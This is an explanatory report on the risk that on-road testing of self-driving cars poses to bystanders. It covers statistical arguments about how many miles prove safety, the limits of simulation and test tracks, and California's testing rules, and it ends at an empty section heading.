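# Testing self-driving cars on public roads and the risk to bystanders

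## What on-road testing is and who it puts at risk

On-road testing means running an unfinished self-driving system in ordinary traffic to find its faults and measure how well it drives. The Google project that later became the company Waymo began doing this in 2009, and many developers have followed. In California alone, companies logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*. (The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, issues the state's testing permits.)

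A company tests a self-driving car on public roads to learn whether it is safe, so people walk, cycle and drive around the car before anyone knows the answer. A bystander is anyone near a test vehicle who, unlike the company and the employee behind the wheel, did not choose to take part, whether on foot, on a bicycle or in another vehicle. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutual Benefit* that a passenger can hear about the risks and decline before getting in, but no company can offer that choice to everyone its car will pass.

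Developers accept this because some faults appear only in traffic. One Google car came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, a situation that developers would be unlikely to put in a simulator. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, noted that the car's driving system was still in development and came with "expectations of failure". In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the danger from such a system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it. A bystander's risk is therefore the product of how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the safeguards fail to catch it. Mediocre software under close supervision may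 be less dangerous to bystanders than better software without supervision.

### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. California's testing rules, the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define the driving task as all the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The definition excludes choosing a destination and scheduling the trip.

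The driving system runs a loop many times a second, starting with sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect the surroundings, while satellite positioning locates the car to within about five metres. That is not precise enough to show which lane the car is in, so the system also matches its sensor data against a detailed map.

Next the software groups the raw sensor signals into objects, each with a position and a size, and classifies them as cars, cyclists, kerbs and so on. It can confuse similar objects, and sometimes it registers an object where there is none. Such mistakes are common enough that developers combine several kinds of sensor.

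The software then predicts the path of each moving object over the next few seconds and plans the car's own path around those predictions. Finally, it turns the wheel, brakes, accelerates, signals or sounds the horn. An early mistake affects every later step. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a fixed object, it will predict that the pedestrian stays put, and it may plan a path straight through the place where the pedestrian is about to be.

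Engineers describe how much of the driving a car does itself using six levels defined by SAE International, a standards body, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises the whole time, even if the car steers and keeps its distance. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, which perform the complete driving task.

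Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ mainly in what happens when the system cannot continue driving. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe stop without help, but it drives only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system has no such restriction. Most of the evidence on testing concerns Level 4 because robotaxi developers are aiming for that level.

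A car's level is based on what its developer is trying to build and indicates almost nothing about how well the car drives today. California's rules cover any vehicle "designed with the goal of" reaching Levels 3 to 5, and having someone on board to monitor it doesn't change its status. A Level 4 prototype that needs human intervention every few miles is still a Level 4 vehicle.

A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developer designs it to handle, such as the roads, area, speeds and weather. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the domain of Waymo's early driverless service near Phoenix, Arizona. It was part of the city's East Valley, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, which rules out most freeway driving. The service could run at any time of day or night, but not in heavy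 rain or dust storms. A safety record from this domain covers fairly slow streets in a dry place, so it would be little evidence of how safely the system would drive on a motorway in snow.

### The usual order of testing

Developers normally test self-driving cars in simulation, then on a closed track, then on public roads with a trained person at the wheel, and finally on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Testing first puts bystanders at risk at the third stage. Developers keep using the earlier methods after that. Waymo, for example, adds events from the road to a library of simulated scenarios and tests later software against them.

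California writes much of this order into law. Before a company tests in public, it must test under controlled conditions that resemble each intended domain as closely as practicable, and it must have "reasonably determined" that driving there is safe. The company makes this judgment about its own car, but the state adds checks. An applicant must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and it must describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The department reviews this and may bring in outside experts.

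**With a safety driver.** A safety driver is a trained person who watches a test vehicle's driving and takes over when it errs. (California's term is "test driver"; the NTSB and Waymo say "vehicle operator".) The rules require this person to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take control immediately. The job is quite unlike driving. Schwall and colleagues explain that Waymo's operators do not navigate or steer while the system is on. They monitor the driving and may wait hours for a conflict.

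A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during a test. Either the person or the system can start one, and most are harmless. According to Schwall and colleagues, only a tiny fraction of Waymo's happen for safety reasons. Waymo's paper counts every disengagement, while California's former reporting rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted only those that followed a detected failure or were needed for safe operation. The same week of driving could therefore produce many more disengagements under one definition than the other. California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026) now requires companies that test with a driver on board to report collisions, braking events, miles travelled and system failures.

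In driverless operation, no person in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, though people may still help from a distance. California distinguishes a remote assistant, who can give the car information or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes. A remote assistant can't replace someone in the car who is ready to brake, so when the software makes a mistake at speed, the car itself has to correct it.

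Bystanders therefore lose a layer of protection when testing moves from one stage to the next, and the state requires a minimum mileage before that step. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles for each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. If a safety driver prevents a crash during those miles, the record shows no crash and does not show what the car would have done alone.

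### Where testing ends and service begins

California law distinguishes fairly clearly between testing a self-driving car and running a commercial service. In testing, a company's own staff, contractors or designees drive the car to assess, demonstrate or validate the system. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them. Under the companion rules, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle is in "deployment" once members of the public operate it, or once the company sells it, leases it or charges fares. These definitions depend on who operates the car and whether money changes hands, not on how finished the software is.

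Self-driving software keeps changing after a company starts charging fares, and the rules expect it to. A company must certify that it will supply updates at least once a year, or as often as safety requires. It needs an amended permit to add a new area, road type, vehicle model or automation level, to change its operating hours, to drop a restriction such as one on fog, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, such an amendment also requires another 25,000 miles of testing. A software update by itself is not on the list. A company could rewrite the part of the program that predicts what pedestrians will do and send it to every car in the fleet, while keeping to the same streets and hours, without needing an amended permit under any of these items.

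The department can also suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys automated functions that it never disclosed. It can restrict an existing service, for example by reducing the size of the fleet or by requiring test drivers in the cars again, which implies that a service can go back to being a test.

A small fix to a system with millions of uneventful miles behind it starts from far more evidence than a prototype does, so not every update is a new experiment. But that evidence always comes from an earlier version. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not intervened in 2019. They used the 2019 software because the current version had already benefited from those same events, which would have made the results misleading. Their figures therefore describe a system that Waymo had replaced by the time they published. The risk to someone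 crossing the street depends on how far today's software differs from the version that produced the safety record and whether anyone in the car is watching it, not on whether the passenger paid.

### How dangerous human drivers are

Calling a test car "safe" or "dangerous" requires a comparison, usually with the human record per 100 million miles driven. The table uses 2024 counts from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The last row uses a vehicle count that the National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces from NHTSA's data.

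| United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists killed | 8,183 | 0.25 |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 |
| Crashes causing non-fatal injury | 1.68 million | 51 |
| All police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 10.9 million | 332 |

Deaths have fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, although winter rates are usually lower than the full-year figure.

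The last two rows of the table differ because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. A company that counts every crash its own cars are in should compare its rate with 332, not 188. If it used 188, a fleet that crashed as often as the average human-driven vehicle would appear to crash almost 80 percent more often.

Many minor crashes are also never reported to the police. NSC puts the 2024 total at about 13.1 million crashes, more than twice the police-reported number. Test fleets may record almost every contact. Waymo's count included contacts as slight as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Comparing such a count with police reports makes the fleet look worse than it is.

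However, matching the average human record is a fairly low bar, because that record includes drivers who are drunk or inattentive. In 2024, 30 percent of deaths came in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver. The death rate also varies by state. The estimated rate for 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, and it was 1.50 in Arizona and 1.11 in California, both popular places for testing. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same city, which is much harder to put together than a national average.

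Traffic deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2024, Americans drove about 84 million miles for every death, roughly nine times the distance that all of California's test cars covered in their most recent reporting year. The evidence on what testing adds to this risk comes from statistical calculation, simulation and track tests, experiments on human supervisors, crash investigations, and the records of test and driverless fleets. The sections below cover this evidence, the rules for expanding a test, and the question of consent.

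## How many miles it would take to show a car is safe

A developer could try to show that a self-driving car is safe by driving it far enough to compare its record with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Any real car will cause some deaths, which raises the distance needed to billions of miles.

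### A test without deaths

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without one is 1 − r. If what happens in one mile has no effect on the next, its chance of getting through n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − r)ⁿ.

The tester wants a clean record that a dangerous car would be unlikely to produce. Under the usual standard, 95 percent confidence, a car with a death rate of r or worse has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The tester therefore sets (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

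n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when r is tiny, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. All the companies testing in California together would need about 30 years at their recent pace of about 9 million miles a year. Pooling their miles would make sense only if their cars were identical.

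The distance depends on how sure the tester wants to be. The same formula gives about 64 million miles for 50 percent confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, and about 420 million for 99 percent. It also depends on how well people drive. The test would have taken 173 million miles at the 1994 death rate of 1.73, and would take about 300 million at the 0.99 estimated for early 2026.

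The formula also appears in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when no part of a car has broken. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that the test limits how often an unsafe car passes by luck, but does not establish a 95 percent probability that a car that passed is safe. If nearly every car that entered the test were unsafe, many of those that passed would be unsafe too.

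If a car drives California's legal minimum of 50,000 miles without a crash, the formula gives 95 percent confidence only that it crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. The average human-driven vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. A car could therefore meet the minimum without a crash and still have a crash rate many times that of human drivers.

### How many people would die in the test

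A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would kill an average of about three people in those 275 million miles, because a distance of 3/r multiplied by a death rate of r is three. It would have only a 5 percent chance of killing nobody and so passing. A car twice as safe as human drivers would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74 percent.

The three deaths could include people inside the test car, but many would be bystanders. In 2024, about one in five people killed on US roads was a pedestrian or cyclist, and others were in a vehicle that somebody else hit. Human drivers would also kill about three people over the same distance. The demonstration therefore causes extra deaths if the test car drives worse than they do, or if its trips add to traffic instead of replacing human ones. Nobody can rule out in advance that the car drives worse, because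 the test is meant to find that out.

A safety driver would prevent some of these deaths but would also keep the developer from seeing what the car would have done alone. To prove by mileage that the car is safe without a safety driver, the developer therefore has to remove the driver before having that proof.

If someone dies during the test, the car fails, and after any redesign the mileage count starts again from zero. The developer can't keep driving until the average improves, because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, that would give a bad car a second chance to pass by luck. A tester could decide before the test to allow one death, but that would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

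### Measuring the death rate

Passing the test shows only that the death rate is below a limit. Estimating the rate itself takes much more driving, because it relies on a count of deaths, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If a fleet records x deaths, the typical chance variation is about √x, and a 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. To bring the margin down to 20 percent, the fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths.

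Estimating a car's death rate to within 20 percent requires 96 deaths, however safe the car is. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the 100-car fleet. A car with half the human death rate would have to drive twice as far.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a car would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. For a car that is truly 20 percent safer, they estimated about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the car would kill about 43 people, compared with 54 for human drivers. The test would still have only a 50 percent chance of showing that the car is safer, because an unlucky run of crashes could hide the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 11 billion miles and about 99 deaths. A car only 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles.

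Kalra and Paddock concluded from these distances that test-driving alone cannot establish safety and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing. Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The 275-million-mile test is becoming feasible, but only if companies put the cars into service first. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem as circular, because only large-scale deployment can settle how safe a car is, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to deploy it.

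### Counting what developers already know

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence. But by the time a car reaches public roads, its developer has run simulations and track tests. The car may also have a separate, simpler safety system that can stop it when the main software fails, and engineers can check a simple system more thoroughly. A statistical method called conservative Bayesian inference can take such evidence into account. Researchers first developed it for conventional safety-critical systems, such as those that protect nuclear plants. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

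Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate before the road test begins. The assessor then updates these probabilities as test miles accumulate. This gives the probability that the car's death rate is below the benchmark, which the RAND method doesn't provide. But nobody has enough evidence to justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no deaths or only one, the details of the prior can largely determine the answer.

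In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only how confident they are that the car already meets an engineering goal, a death rate well below the human one, and a minimum death rate that no car could beat because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit both statements, and the assessor uses whichever gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the test produces no deaths, this worst-case prior contains only two possibilities, that the car only just meets its goal or that it is only just worse than a human driver.

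In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets it, which is odds of 9 to 1. To be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. Over this distance, a car that meets the goal has a 99 percent chance of a clean record, about 2.1 times the 47 percent chance for a car just worse than human drivers.

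Prior evidence therefore cuts the distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. But if the assessor starts out only 10 percent confident, the odds have to grow 171-fold, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. The two methods give the same answer when the assessor's initial confidence is about 50 percent. A more doubtful assessor needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock asked for.

The saving depends on being 90 percent sure, before the road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. That is a very strong belief to hold about a car when engineers cannot fully verify its main software, and Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to justify such beliefs. Betschinske and colleagues object that there is no standard method for turning engineering knowledge into a prior belief. Until there is one, they recommend treating all death rates as equally likely at the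 start, which brings the required distance back to 275 million miles.

The lower figure also holds only if nobody dies during the test. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues' formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst-case prior then includes a car whose death rate is so close to the floor that a death would be almost impossible, so a single death is strong evidence against the assessor's optimism. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death would require a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. The developer might therefore never be able to drive the required miles with the same car.

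### Representative roads and independent failures

Both methods treat the car as having one fixed chance of a fatal crash per mile. This assumption holds only if the test roads resemble the roads where the car will later drive, and a failure in one mile does not make another more likely in the next.

The human benchmark has to match those roads too, and the choice of benchmark greatly changes the distance required. At New Mexico's 2025 death rate, the zero-death test would take about 190 million miles, while at Rhode Island's much lower rate it would take almost 640 million. Developers could learn faster by choosing difficult routes, but they would then have to correct for the unusual mix of routes. Betschinske and colleagues found no published estimate of how much road testing this would save.

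Even a move to easier conditions makes old evidence less useful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count for only as much as about 120 summer ones.

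Failures may also come in clusters, because a stretch of road or a change in the weather that causes one mistake can cause several. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who suspects this might be happening. As miles without a failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually begins to fall. A very long record without failures might mean that the car is excellent, that the test was too easy, or that the testers missed some failures, and more miles of the same kind cannot show which.

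A few isolated failures can help the case that a car is safe, because they show that the test can expose faults. Salako and Zhao's result means that developers need separate evidence that their test was hard enough. The result describes the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that failure-free miles normally count against a car.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

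The assumption that the car stays the same is the one that fails most often in practice. Developers test cars to find and fix faults, so a car that has driven 275 million miles will almost certainly have run many versions of its software.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. Because a small change rarely ruins a system, they think the old evidence is still relevant, "but a little less so". It is hard to decide how much less, since fixing one bug sometimes introduces another. Software that learns from data makes this harder, because retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations the developer did not intend to affect.

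Zhao and colleagues calculated the loss. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to pass in their main example. The table shows how many more miles the new version has to drive without a death to reach the same 95 percent confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
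| 80 percent | About 170 million |

A one percent doubt about the update requires 19 million miles of testing, and a 20 percent doubt requires more than twice the distance of the original test. Ignoring the old version and starting again would require only 69 million miles if the assessor were 90 percent confident that the car meets its goal. In this example, the assessor has no such separate confidence in the new version, only a belief about how it compares with the old one.

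If the assessor thinks an update might have made the car less safe, evidence that the old version was superb is of little use in judging the new one, and more miles on the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, showed how to avoid this problem for updates that should improve a car however safe it already was, such as an additional, independent safety monitor. Miles on the old version then keep adding confidence, but only up to a limit. If the assessor is 90 percent sure that the update was an improvement, even an endless clean record from the old version guarantees no more than 90 percent confidence in the new one, and any further confidence has to come from testing the new version.

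A developer also can't rely on its cars' record of steady improvement. Zhao and colleagues note that an improving trend doesn't guarantee that every update makes the car safer. If the latest update makes it more dangerous, a forecast based on the trend won't reflect the added danger until the next failure, which may be a crash involving bystanders that the testing was supposed to prevent.

### Crashes are quicker to count than deaths

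Minor crashes happen far more often than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same three calculations for reported injuries and crashes, using the 2013 human rates.

| What the miles would show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
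| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than the human one (80 percent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Each figure in the second row requires about 96 events. Reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so a fleet would record 96 crashes in roughly 1/174 of the distance it would take to record 96 deaths. Most of those crashes would be minor, and together they would harm bystanders far less than 96 deaths would.

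Large fleets now pass that number quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, enough to estimate a crash rate to within about 8 percent. The crashes involved three software versions. If each accounted for a third of them, the margin for a single version would be about 13 percent, which is still useful. No developer could measure the death rate for a single version so quickly.

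A low crash rate is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a low death rate. In 2024, the United States had about 157 police-reported crashes for every road death, but that ratio reflects the mistakes people make, and software makes different ones. A self-driving car might avoid nearly all the minor collisions human drivers have in car parks and still fail to recognise a person crossing a dark road.

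It therefore matters whether the developer records the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned move. It can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by not stepping in when there is. They found that if the log lists both only as failures, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can become dangerously overconfident.

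## What simulation and test tracks can and cannot replace

Developers can find many of a self-driving car's faults without exposing any bystander to them. They can run the software in the background while a person drives, test it on simulated streets, or drive the real car towards dummies on a closed track. They can also repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, which would be unacceptable in traffic.

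No simulator or test track matches public roads exactly, and the differences can mislead engineers in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls it false confidence when a simulator fails to expose a real fault, and a false alarm when it produces a failure that does not occur in reality. False alarms mostly waste engineers' time, but false confidence endangers bystanders because the car reaches the road with the fault still in it.

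### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the driving software runs on live or recorded sensor data while a person drives. Linklaters' *Shadow mode as the next step towards driverless cars* explains that the software makes its own decisions, which have no effect on the car, and engineers compare them with the driver's. If the software would have accelerated where the driver braked, the engineers look for the cause. The method uses real sensors in real traffic and adds no risk beyond that of ordinary driving. It works well for finding perception mistakes, such as a missed cyclist.

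Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the software had been driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the driver slows down, and the pedestrian crosses, but the software would have kept going. The pedestrian might then have stepped back, or kept walking and been hit. The recording contains neither outcome, because the real car slowed down and that affected everything the sensors picked up afterwards. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 post on Brad Templeton's blog Brad Ideas, concludes that shadow mode tests only the software's decision at each instant.

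Small errors therefore never accumulate. Software that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second would cross the lane line within 20 seconds if it were steering. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log shows only a series of tiny disagreements. Practitioners surveyed for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) similarly complained that the effect of perception errors on the rest of the system is hard to measure without feedback.

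Engineers call a test open-loop if the software's actions have no effect on what it encounters next, and closed-loop if they do. A good open-loop score can mean little because, according to *LaWanle* (2026), a model can do well on one popular open-loop benchmark largely by continuing the car's current motion. The paper cites closed-loop simulations of imminent collisions, modelled on European crash-avoidance tests, in which two well-known research models crashed in 89 and 93 percent of runs. These situations were deliberately hard, so the figures don't indicate how often the models would crash in everyday driving. But they do show that software can agree with human drivers in an open-loop test and still fail to avoid collisions when it controls the car.

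### Simulation built from recorded drives

A closed-loop simulator can model how other road users respond to the software's driving, which shadow mode cannot show. The developer takes a recorded drive and replaces the original car with a simulated one driven by the software under test. In the method described in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), the other road users follow their recorded paths until the software's driving differs too much from the original driver's, and then the computer controls them so that they react to the car. *Sim2Val* (2025) switched at a fixed time instead, replaying 2 seconds of an event from a real test car and then simulating the next 8 seconds.

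Simulation is a good way to find errors in prediction and planning, and to check that an update has not brought back an old fault. With *X-World 1.6* (2026), engineers start the simulation shortly before a known failure and see whether the software repeats it. Simulation is also cheap enough to use on a huge scale. Waymo (2026) reports billions of simulated miles, many times the distance its driverless cars have driven on roads.

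However, once the software departs from the recording, the simulator must use a model to predict the pedestrian's reaction. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, describe a significant shortage of real data for building and checking such models, especially on human behaviour. The predictions can be badly wrong. Drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, but *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that two earlier programs for generating crashes mostly made the other car accelerate into the conflict. A simulator would raise false alarms if its drivers behaved like this, and would hide real faults if they always yielded.

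### Simulating the sensors

Many simulators skip the sensors and give the software a ready-made list of nearby objects and their positions. This is fast, but it doesn't test whether the software can recognise a pedestrian from sensor data. To test the complete system, a simulator has to generate the camera images, lidar points and radar signals.

In 2018, Brad Ideas described radar as almost impossible to simulate and lidar as nearly impossible to simulate perfectly, and compared simulated camera images to a good video game. Differences between simulated and real sensor data can change how a car drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same driving system in reality, in a standard simulator, and in a simulator with camera views reconstructed from real recordings. The system never completed the scenario in the standard simulator. With the reconstructed views, it completed every run and stayed closer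 to its real path. The results are preliminary, but in this test the failures in the standard simulator did not reflect how the system drove in reality.

Reconstructed views break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera filmed the scene from there. Developers now use world models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of video to generate what the sensors would detect after each action the car takes. Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar data, and an engineer can type a request for snow, a flood or an elephant in the road.

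A realistic simulated image is weak evidence that the software will react as it would to the real scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change the car's behaviour, while a tiny timing error can decide whether it brakes soon enough. A simulator also has to reproduce the sensors' mistakes. If a real car brakes hard for an object that isn't there but the simulated sensors show an empty road, the fault won't appear in the simulation.

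### Closed tracks with dummies

On a closed track, the car, its sensors, its brakes and the road surface are all real. The other road users are usually dummies on low robotic platforms, which a car can drive over without damage. Track tests are therefore good at finding faults in the physical system, such as weak braking or a delay between detecting an object and reacting to it.

Test-track scenes are much simpler than a real street. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) found that the dummies were too rigid, moved in straight lines, one at a time, against an empty background, and did not react to the car. A car that passes has shown that it can stop for a child-sized figure crossing an open road, but it may still fail to pick out a child between parked vans or tell from someone's posture that they are about to step out. Practitioners told Knauss, Schröder and colleagues that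 test tracks could not stage complex scenes with many moving objects (*Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles*, 2017). In a newer method, a real car drives on an empty track while a computer simulates traffic around it.

### Accelerated evaluation

Simulating ordinary traffic is slow, as test driving is, because dangerous events are rare. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018) describes accelerated evaluation, which skews the sample to make these events more common and then corrects the result for that skew. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling.

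Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the self-driving car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 5 percent of these cases. That makes 5 crashes per million trips, so a simulation of ordinary traffic would need about 5 million trips to produce 25 crashes. If the tester instead makes another driver run the light on half of all simulated trips, 1,000 trips will include 500 red-light runners and produce about 25 crashes.

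The tester then gives each crash a weight, which is the real probability of the situation divided by its probability in the test:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

Each of the 25 crashes has a weight of 0.0002, so together they count as 0.005 crashes. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives the correct rate of 5 crashes per million trips, with one five-thousandth of the driving.

The estimate depends on knowing how often people run red lights. If they do it twice as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. The method also doesn't help with dangers the tester did not think to make more common. A crash on a trip without a red-light runner would have a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a crash with one. A single crash of this kind would raise the estimate to about 2,000 per million trips, so the result would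 depend heavily on whether one happened to occur during the test.

Arief and colleagues also proposed starting road tests on routes and at times of day with a low estimated risk, then adding riskier ones as the estimates improve. In a numerical experiment, this method reached the required accuracy after 100 trials, while choosing trials at random took 564. The experiment used recorded human driving and assumed that the car would do at least as well, which a tester can't assume about a prototype.

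### The Michigan tests

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods at the University of Michigan. They designed a two-part test that an outside examiner could give to any self-driving car without access to its code. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that may be less capable than commercial ones.

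**The driver licensing test** checks basic skills in 14 scenarios, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. These scenarios represent 71.5 percent of crashes in the kind of city driving under test. Each scenario has 33 to 84 cases with different speeds and distances. The team graded the difficulty of each case by calculating how hard the car would have to brake and comparing this with recorded human driving. In the hardest cases, the car has to brake harder than people do in 99 percent of such encounters. The team left out trivial cases and cases where no car could avoid a collision. The software drives each case three times, and it fails the whole scenario if it collides once.

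In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crossing but failed 26 of the 33 cases away from one. In one of those failures, which the team had rated low-risk, the pedestrian was almost 15 metres away at the start, and the car braked too late and too gently. Autoware also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

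**The driving intelligence test** estimates a crash rate. The software drives laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test town, among randomly behaving traffic. At each dangerous moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves up to 3,000 times as likely. It then reweights the results as in the example above.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles, compared with about one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. Testing also revealed a fault that nobody had scripted. In one roundabout, the car got stuck trying to replan its path if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The team reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

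The simulator gave the software the exact positions of all other vehicles, so the crash rate reflects only the software's decisions. Real sensors would probably have raised it. The team checked the realism of the traffic by comparing human drivers' crash rates, which were 2.93 per million miles in the simulator and 3.00 in reality. But they had tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to the same Michigan crash records, so the match is not independent evidence that the traffic was realistic. Only very large errors in the simulator could produce a thousandfold difference by themselves, but much smaller errors could change whether a car with a crash rate near the human rate appears safer or less safe than human drivers.

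The team also tested real cars at the Mcity track. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual traffic and crashed in ways consistent with the simulation, although it too received exact positions rather than using its sensors. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving, using its own sensors, passed all ten cases with a dummy car and a dummy child at about 20 miles per hour. Ten passes are encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in four.

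### How well simulated results match real ones

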